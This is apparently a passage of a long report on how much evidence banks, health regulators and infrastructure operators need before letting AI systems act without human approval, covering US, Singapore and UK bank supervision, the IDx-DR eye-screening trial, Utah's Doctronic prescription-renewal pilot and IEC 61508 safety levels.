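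Novelty seems a weak reason for leaving agents out altogether, because effective challenge, comparison with outcomes and extra limits on a system used before its validation is finished don't depend on how the system works. Novelty is a better reason for not prescribing particular tests, which could be out of date within a year.

When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, released the guidance, it said the three agencies would ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents (OCC, 2026). In June this request for information was still only a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology. It asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe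 adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That question is similar to how to supervise a staged release, but the request doesn't replace the promised inquiry into agents and model risk.

### What examiners now look at

By June, without waiting for the replies, examiners were asking banks about kill switches, human oversight and what would happen if a vendor failed, CNA's sources said. By October the questions had become more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three federal agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions and how banks would shut the agents down.

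State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term that also covers ordinary AI systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Hsu and colleagues use the same reasoning to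 grade actions by how hard they are to undo.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds as uses that may get closer attention. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, numbered in the opposite direction from most scales of autonomy. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 is the lowest risk, where people control the system and no customer or financial data is exposed, and Tier 1 is the most critical, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or money.

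Two of the framework's points go beyond what banks usually do for statistical models. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its vendor changes it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that monitoring may have to cover rare events that could do material harm as well as average performance. An agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly can still be unacceptable if its errors on the other 0.1% do material harm.

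The framework creates no new duties, though. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator but notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework assigns no fixed controls to its tiers. If a bank puts a payment agent in Tier 1, examiners may scrutinize its tests, but the framework doesn't specify how many clean trials are enough, so two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent.

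### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), whose SAFR framework covers checks at runtime, included agents in its general guidelines on AI risk management. The guidelines, proposed in November 2025, also cover generative AI and older models. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and grade each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The grade would determine how strictly the firm tests, supervises and monitors that use. MAS has also worked with an industry consortium, MindForge, on a toolkit of practices for putting the guidelines into effect.

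By the start of 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had said it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing duties, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. Its AI Live Testing scheme lets firms try out AI systems in real markets with its support. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the UK's approach as "wait and see" and wanted the FCA to explain how its existing rules apply to AI.

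Singapore's approach is more helpful to a bank deciding which agents to test hardest, while the British one makes it clearer who is responsible for a failure. Live testing could also provide evidence that laboratory trials can't. Neither approach sets a failure rate, so in all three countries a bank that wants to let an agent act alone must decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

### A financial-crime agent, from recommending to closing

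Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. An analyst investigates each alert and either closes it or passes it on, and the bank may then file a suspicious-activity report with the government. Most of this work is reading and writing, which makes it an attractive task to give to agents. Hsu and colleagues use it for one of their two worked examples of a reliability claim.

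Their agent investigates an alert from start to finish and recommends what to do, but an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case (tier T2). It handles only retail customers and two patterns, rapid movement of funds and "structuring", in which someone splits up transactions to avoid attention. The rest of the claim reads as follows:

| Part of the claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
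| Permitted | Read case data, query transactions, look up policy, draft an account of the case, recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited | Close a case, file a report, notify the customer, freeze an account, contact a third party, share customer data outside the case |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited closure, filing or customer contact; no invented facts in a draft; reliable detection of cases outside its domain; verified handling of customer data |
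| Excluded | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other countries |
| Valid for | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, safeguards or patterns covered |

The ban on invented facts belongs among the floors because an analyst with a long queue may copy a fluent draft into a report without checking every transaction in it, and any invented fact would then reach the authorities as a false statement about a customer. The ban on contacting customers also has a legal basis, because American law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them.

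Suppose the bank now wants the agent to close low-scoring alerts alone. Closing an alert is more consequential than recommending closure, so the old claim no longer applies. The agent would also move to T3, where it handles the work itself and hands over what it can't resolve. Hsu and colleagues describe such an agent in trade surveillance. It closes low-scoring alerts with a written rationale and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern.

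Overall accuracy would be almost useless as evidence. Say the bank gets 1,000 low-scoring alerts each working day, of which 1% are really suspicious. An agent that closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. The figure that matters is the miss rate, the share of suspicious alerts that the agent closes, and the bank can measure it only on suspicious alerts. If the agent misses none in the test, the requirements at 95% confidence are:

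| Miss rate to rule out | Suspicious alerts needed | Random low-scoring alerts needed to find them | Suspicious alerts missed per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 2,900 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | about 5,900 | 10 or 11 |
| 1% | 299 | about 29,900 | 2 |

The last column assumes 21 working days a month, which gives 210 suspicious alerts. That is too few new alerts to rule out a 1% miss rate before a one-month claim expires, so the bank would have to reuse old cases or settle for ruling out a 5% miss rate.

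Old cases are easier to obtain, since the bank can take hundreds from its files. But they are the cases that analysts recognised, so a test built from them can't show whether the agent misses the same things analysts miss. Banks also seldom learn whether a report led to anything, so for most alerts the agent's answer can only be checked against expert judgement. A better test would mix old cases with invented ones and a random sample of recent low-scoring alerts, and have two senior investigators judge the sample without seeing the agent's recommendation.

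The bank should give its analysts the same test. If they miss 8% of suspicious alerts and the agent's miss rate is below 5%, keeping the analysts in charge lets more laundering through. If they miss 2%, the bank needs a much larger test before it can claim the agent is as good.

The bank also has to test what the agent does with alerts it shouldn't handle. An alert that looks like structuring may turn out to involve a shell company, which is outside the claim, and the agent must then stop and pass the alert on.

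Hsu and colleagues classify closing a case as partly reversible, but a bank can reopen a case only if someone notices that it was wrongly closed. If analysts review a random tenth of closed alerts and the agent misses 5% of the suspicious ones, they will find about one miss a month, which is too few to show whether the agent is getting worse. The bank could detect a decline much sooner by adding known suspicious cases to the agent's queue, provided that the agent can't tell them from real ones.

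Even a thorough test may not stay valid for long, because launderers adapt. If they learn that the bank closes low-scoring alerts automatically, they will try to score low. The bank can also change which alerts the agent handles by retuning the statistical model that scores them. Different cases then become low-scoring, and the earlier test results no longer describe the agent's work. Retuning the scoring model should therefore count as a material change to the agent's deployment, even if the agent is unchanged.

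### Filing reports and releasing wires

Letting an agent file a report is harder to justify than letting it close an alert. Filing has legal effect, and the bank can't undo it by correcting its own records. The agent could also miss a report, which leaves a crime undetected, or file an unnecessary one, which brings an innocent customer to the attention of the authorities. A test would therefore need hundreds of cases that call for a report and hundreds that don't, and someone would have to check every factual statement in the drafts. Even if none of 299 drafts contained an invented fact, up to 1% of later reports still might.

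Letting an agent file reports without review also has less benefit than letting it close alerts. The agent has already done most of the work by gathering the evidence and writing the draft, so having an analyst spend ten minutes checking it adds little to the cost. Having analysts read 1,000 low-scoring alerts a day is expensive. A bank could reasonably let an agent close alerts but never file reports.

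Releasing a wire is irreversible too, but here a bank can at least state the most it could lose. Suppose an agent releases 200 wires a day of up to $50,000 each, and the bank tolerates an expected loss of $10,000 a day. By the loss-budget rule it needs

n ≥ 3 × 200 × $50,000 / $10,000 = 3,000

clean trials. If the wires can be as large as $1 million, it needs 60,000. As with refunds, fraudsters may find a trick that the trials missed, so the bank also needs a hard cap on the daily total, like the capital threshold that brokers must enforce on orders.

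Some financial systems already act without approval. Hsu and colleagues give real-time card-fraud decisions as an example of their highest tier, T4. The software approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, faster than any person could, but only within preset rules. A wrongly declined card is a nuisance that the bank can usually put right, and the card's limits cap the loss from a wrongly approved payment. Mistakes by an agent that releases large wires are harder to correct, and no such limit caps the loss.

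### How well finance agents perform

Published results fall well short of what these tasks would require. In 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI released the Finance Agent Benchmark, in which agents use public filings and web searches to answer analysts' questions about companies. The best model in the original study answered fewer than half correctly. Models have improved since, but the best 2026 model on *FinancialAuditBench* failed 31% of the time in a single run.

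Those error rates don't apply to alert triage, which may be much easier than an audit. A bank can also give its agent a narrower job, better instructions and more restricted tools than a benchmark does. But even a failure rate of 0.54%, the lowest in Bousetouane's tests of different set-ups, would be too high for releasing wire transfers. If the agent released 200 a day, about one would be bad, and a bank willing to lose $10,000 a day would have to cap each transfer at about $9,000.

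Banks mostly describe the scale of their own agents' use. Hsu and colleagues report that DBS, a Singaporean bank, has agents that draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that BNY has more than 125 AI uses in operation. Neither figure measures how often the agents are wrong. Drafting is a sensible place to start because an employee can correct a draft before it affects anyone, and those corrections are the kind of evidence a bank would need before giving an agent more freedom.

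A shared set of suspicious alerts would help smaller banks most, because many of them will never see 299 in a month or even a year. Hsu and colleagues plan a shared test environment for one area of finance, but it is the last of their five phases and probably the most expensive. The shared alerts would have to stay hidden from developers and also from money launderers, who could learn from them which patterns the banks look for.

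## Healthcare: diagnosis, prescribing and clinical agents

A bank must decide for itself how many suspicious alerts to test its agent on before the agent closes any alone. Medicine has an established method for such questions, the clinical trial, in which researchers set pass marks in advance and compare a test or treatment with a trusted standard. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, authorised a system that had been through a trial to detect a diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. In January 2026 Utah announced that another AI system would renew prescriptions. The evidence for it was much weaker, and seven months later a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

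### An eye test that went through a trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is a diagnostic system that brings the examination to ordinary clinics. A member of staff takes four photographs, one algorithm checks that they are clear enough, and another decides whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. IDx-DR performs one fixed task and uses no tools, so it isn't an agent, but it makes a medical decision without human approval.

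Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers locked the software before the study began, and the clinics' own staff operated it after four hours of training. To get the right answers, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and scans of the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software was therefore judged against better images than it had. For the 819 patients with complete results, it scored:

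| Measure | Pass mark set beforehand | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of patients with the disease whom it detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity: the share of other patients whom it cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The measured sensitivity exceeded the 85% threshold, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be too low. Only 198 of the patients had the disease, and the system detected it in 173 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the system had been wrong about all 40 patients whose reference grading was incomplete.

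A refund agent that got one case in eight wrong would be useless, but that miss rate is acceptable for the eye test because most of the 25 patients it missed had less advanced disease, which another examination might still catch in time. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will examine them before treating anything. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, although they examined different patients.

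The trial also shows how much a laboratory result can overstate a system's accuracy in the clinic. An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. At that rate, the system would have missed about six of the trial's 198 cases instead of 25. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the trial's better reference images, lower-quality photographs taken by clinic staff, and less selective choice of patients.

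The FDA's authorisation closely matches what the trial tested. It covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The youngest participant was 22, and none had a history of the disease. The trial wasn't designed to test for other eye diseases, and the software didn't flag six people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software tests for only one disease, so a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

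The manufacturer later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. The new camera led to a new trial, even though the purpose of the test hadn't changed. The manufacturer funded the trial, which ran at eight primary care sites, and the FDA advised on the endpoints. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* calls the study preregistered, although enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and the registration is dated 29 March.

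Other developers have done the same. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. In both this work and the IDx-DR trial, some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer of the system being tested. Outside graders and preset endpoints reduce the resulting risk of bias but do not remove it. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

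### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a New York health company, lasts 12 months. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

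A patient who needs a prescription renewed visits a website, proves their identity and pays $4. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. It can renew about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but not controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

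The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Four mismatches in 500 would put the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. But the company did the review itself, and urgent-care cases mainly test whether the system can work out what is wrong today, while renewing a drug for a condition such as high blood pressure requires knowing what has changed since the last prescription.

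### What 250 reviewed renewals could establish

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the agreement's three phases. A doctor first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and finally checks a random sample. Published accounts differ on the numbers. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Becker's Hospital Review say that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Healthesystems says the first phase covers 250 patients in total and the second another 1,000.

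The difference matters a great deal. By the zero-failure rule, 250 correct renewals in one class would put its failure rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

If the 250 renewals are spread over the whole list, they average 1.3 per drug, and some drugs may not appear at all. Even 250 per class can include too few renewals of a dangerous drug to reveal a problem if most are for a common one. If 240 are for one medicine and 10 for another, the test rules out only failure rates above 26% for the second.

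A rate of 1.2% is also high for a frequent task, since at 10,000 renewals a year it would mean about 120 wrong ones. A fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of not appearing in a run of 250. If the reviewing doctors notice only 60% of wrong renewals, the bound rises to 2%.

More reviews of the same kind wouldn't solve two other problems. A doctor who checks a renewal on the day it is issued can't see a bleed it causes two months later. The renewals also may not be independent, because many patients return for a second or third prescription. If the system misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong.

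### The first five months

The state published results in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the fullest account. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the referred cases didn't need referral.

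These aren't the 250 clean trials in the calculation. If every request for more information counts as a failure, 250 renewals would contain about 22 failures. If only the 3% that neither doctor supported count, there would be seven or eight. A system with that 3% failure rate would produce 250 clean renewals in a row about once in 2,000 attempts. Asking for a blood test is less serious than finding a dangerous prescription, so the state could reasonably exclude many of these cases. But it would first need to define a failure, and in its letter describing the phases it requires "consistent safety" without giving a pass mark.

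The 97% figure is also inflated, because a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned but none that the first had approved. Both doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctors might not have known about it.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison, reporting that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. This suggests that the system's judgement is close to that of the company's doctors when both have the same facts, but it doesn't show whether those facts are sufficient. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could answer that question if the evaluators look at patients' full medical records.

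About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Ratings of the disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the absence of reported incidents mostly shows that the system and the doctor are safe together. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

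Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications where it has been too cautious. Fewer patients would then wait unnecessarily for a doctor, but the system would also renew some borderline prescriptions that it now passes on to a doctor. The 91% agreement doesn't cover those cases and might not hold for them, so the company would have to test them separately.

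### What the doctors objected to

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, which they had learned about only after it launched. They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, where a clinician would have to decide whether the drug caused it.

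The state refused to suspend the programme because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It gave a stronger reply in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the system with ordinary rather than ideal practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue after a limited review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm.

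According to the memorandum, this comparison is limited because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's system has only a text conversation and a record of which prescriptions a pharmacy filled. That record doesn't reliably include recent blood tests, blood pressure or new diagnoses, which matter most in long-term illness. The office considered requiring either access to the patient's health record or a free video appointment for renewal. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline.

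Part of its reasoning doesn't hold up. The office argued that compulsory access would add little safety, partly because a doctor reviews every renewal in Phase 1. But the later phases remove that review, so it can't justify weaker requirements for them. The office's other argument, that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, is undermined by the safeguards it proposed in the same document:

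| Drug | Main concern | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Effects on heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Screening questions before each refill, current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, then reviews twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Blood sugar, bone loss and the adrenal glands | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
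| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Salt levels and blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the office now wanted laboratory results for four drugs on it. The original operational design domain was therefore too wide, and doctors' criticism revealed this when the agreement rates had not. The state's slides say it has removed one drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says two.

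The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the malpractice waiver altogether and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic had reportedly bought malpractice insurance covering the system, but that does little for a patient who has waived the right to bring a malpractice claim. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

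Utah approved three more pilots in October. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the plan includes outside evaluators. One company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions, and another, Expect Fitness, will plan pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

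The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic in one respect, because its system prescribes new treatments. It scans the patient's face and chooses from eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% each month. No failures in 100 patients would rule out a failure rate above 3%, and none in all 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6%. These are weak bounds, but the most likely harm is red or peeling skin. The medical board will choose a physician to oversee the reviews, so Nolla won't rely only on its own doctors, as Doctronic does.

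### American and European device rules

IDx-DR, which recommends an appointment, needed a trial, but Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions, did not. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices, while the states regulate medical professionals. The FDA treated IDx-DR as a device. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The evidence a developer needs can therefore depend more on its product's legal category than on what a mistake would do to a patient.

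American law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation, and the FDA's 2026 guidance covers this exemption. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals who can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The developer of a prescription-renewal system might argue that it qualifies while a doctor approves each prescription, but once the system sends prescriptions on its own, no professional reviews its recommendations.

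For AI that counts as a device, the FDA's predetermined change control plans let a manufacturer get certain updates approved in advance. These plans work better for updates that a developer can specify, such as retraining an image-quality check and testing it on a fixed set of photographs, than for a rented language model. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft.

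Doctronic's changes go through a contract instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the office's director to amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The company's monthly reports include its rate of agreement with doctors, and the state can end the contract at any time. This lets Utah react quickly, as it did with the drug list. It also makes possible what Mello calls "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received.

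The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software partly by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but moves up to IIb or III if a decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an outside body, so a renewal agent that counted as a device would probably need this assessment before sale. The regulation also imposes duties to document a device and monitor it in use. Non-binding guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains how these duties fit with the AI Act.

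Neither system specifies how to test an agent that acts over many steps. Mirto and colleagues find that regulators have stated what evidence they expect, but that the engineering research that should provide methods for producing it is still fragmented.

### Studies with real patients

Results from real patients deserve more weight than those from invented ones, but the comparator and the outcome matter as well:

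| Evidence | Cases | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | 819 real patients | An outside reading centre with better images | Missed disease and false alarms |
| AEYE-DS studies | More than 1,200 real patients | Review by several experts | Detection of disease |
| Doctronic before launch | 500 urgent-care cases | Physicians' treatment plans | Agreement |
| Doctronic, first five months | Real requests for renewal | The company's own doctors | Agreement, with separate reports of incidents |

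Simulations can add rare and dangerous cases, but they don't estimate harm in practice. Bousetouane's healthcare tests consisted of scenarios with traps, and Mirto and colleagues say their medical case study is constructed and isn't empirical evidence.

None of the studies in the table compares patients' later health with that of similar patients under ordinary care. The closest evidence comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. Higher completion is a benefit that wouldn't show up in measures of the AI's agreement with doctors, though it doesn't show that more patients kept their sight.

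A similar trial of renewals would randomly assign patients to the AI system or their usual route, then compare hospital admissions and days without medicine. Suppose 1% of patients on the usual route have a serious problem within 90 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%, at the standard 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group. That is far more than 250, but possible for a company that hopes to operate in several states. The trial would also settle part of the dispute between Utah and its doctors, because it would measure harm from both missed and bad refills.

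### What clinical AI can do without approval

The evidence supports autonomous referral for diabetic retinopathy, but only for the population and cameras tested. It also supports letting a system like Doctronic's gather a patient's history and pass doubtful requests to a doctor, provided a doctor is available before the medicine runs out.

The evidence doesn't yet support unsupervised renewal of Doctronic's whole list. A sensible first step would be 30-day renewals of the drugs with the mildest likely harms, for patients whose recent records the system can see, once independent doctors have checked a few thousand of these renewals. Acne creams may need less testing because mistakes with them do little damage. Even the state's proposals require regular doctor visits for patients on blood thinners or long-term steroids.

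An agent should still need a clinician's approval to change a dose, start a drug with serious side effects or order treatment in a hospital's records. Good results in eye screening or prescription renewals are almost no evidence of how well it would do these tasks.

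## Infrastructure: power, transport, industrial control and cloud services

In Utah, a doctor can catch the prescription system's mistakes one patient at a time. Operators of power grids, railways, chemical plants and cloud platforms have less chance to catch mistakes this way, because one wrong command can affect thousands of people at once.

Failures in these systems also spread. Suppose three identical power lines carry 240 megawatts into a city, 80 on each, and each line can carry 130. If one fails, the other two carry 120 each and the city keeps its power. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry all 240, so its protective equipment disconnects it and the city loses power. Grid operators therefore follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single component.

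Some actions cannot be reversed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts committing code to a repository, which a developer can undo, with sending commands to an industrial chemical process. A sequence of actions can also do damage before it reaches a safe final state. If an agent has to replace two of three power lines and disconnects both old ones first, the remaining line overloads, even though the finished arrangement would have satisfied N-1, the rule that a grid must keep working after losing any one component. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for using agents in energy systems, lists this among the problems to solve.

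Operators also can't cause blackouts to find out how an agent handles them, so they have to rely largely on simulators, which differ from the real grid in ways that may matter. *A-CPES* adds that an agent may choose which simulation to use while running. If it picks one that is too simple, it could approve its own mistake.

### Failure-rate targets and independent protection

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or are often needed, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule for trials without a failure:

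| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A company with 100 identical units could reach the SIL 1 figure in about four months, but SIL 4 would still take 340 years. The public would be exposed to any failures in the meantime.

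For rarely needed functions, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead limits the chance of failure each time the function is used. At SIL 2, the chance must be below one in 100. Testers can show this with 299 successful shutdowns in a row, and they can test a simple switch this way on a workbench.

Engineers use such devices to avoid having to prove that a complicated control system almost never fails. IEC 61508 doesn't let them claim that an ordinary control system, one not built as a safety system, has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Suppose each of those failures would overheat a tank, and a separate pressure switch that cuts the heat fails at most once in 100 demands. Then

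accidents per year = dangerous control failures per year × chance that the switch fails = 0.088 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0009

This is about one accident in 1,100 years, and nobody had to run a test for anything like that long.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from analysis. An engineer can list most of the ways a simple switch might fail, such as a broken spring or contacts that weld together, and can design the system so that losing power puts it in its safe state, with the heat off. The team can test this by pulling the plug. Nobody can list the ways a language model might fail, so engineers can't analyze an agent this way.

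The calculation also assumes that the control system and the switch fail independently. If 5% of the dangerous control failures also disable the switch, perhaps because both depend on the same faulty sensor, the switch fails in about 6% of cases instead of 1%. The tank then has an accident about once in 190 years. An agent that controls the heat should therefore have no access to the switch's settings, and the switch needs its own sensor.

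A language-model agent could run such a process, but it shouldn't serve as its protection. The agent's reliability still matters when there is a switch, because an agent that overheated the tank once a week would need the switch 52 times a year and cause an accident about every two years. Testers can measure failure rates of that size. To show that the agent overheats the tank less than once a year, they need to run one unit for three years, or 100 units for 11 days, without a failure.

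Some systems cannot be stopped safely. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying, and shutting down a power grid causes a blackout. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Simplex, an arrangement for vehicles and robots that can switch from an advanced controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified, even if nobody knows how the advanced controller works. This suits language models well, provided that the switch happens early enough for the simpler controller to recover the system.

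### Grid agents: advice, approval and control

Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. For power systems, they want explicit boundaries between advice, action that an operator has approved, and autonomous control. The example of an overloaded line and the suggested tests are added here:

| Boundary | What the agent does about an overloaded line | What the operator should test |
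|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends moving load to other lines | Whether the advice is correct and timely, and whether staff notice when it is wrong |
| Operator-approved action | Prepares the switching sequence and carries it out after approval | Every intermediate state, and how carefully staff review the sequence |
| Autonomous control | Switches the lines itself | The agent's failure rate, the independent protection and the fallback |

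Even advice can cause harm, because operators under time pressure may follow it without checking. Al-Refai and colleagues discuss GAIA, a language-model system that advises grid dispatchers and leaves decisions to them. In rare events, it could give the correct recommendation too late or without enough urgency. A test that scored only correctness would have passed those answers.

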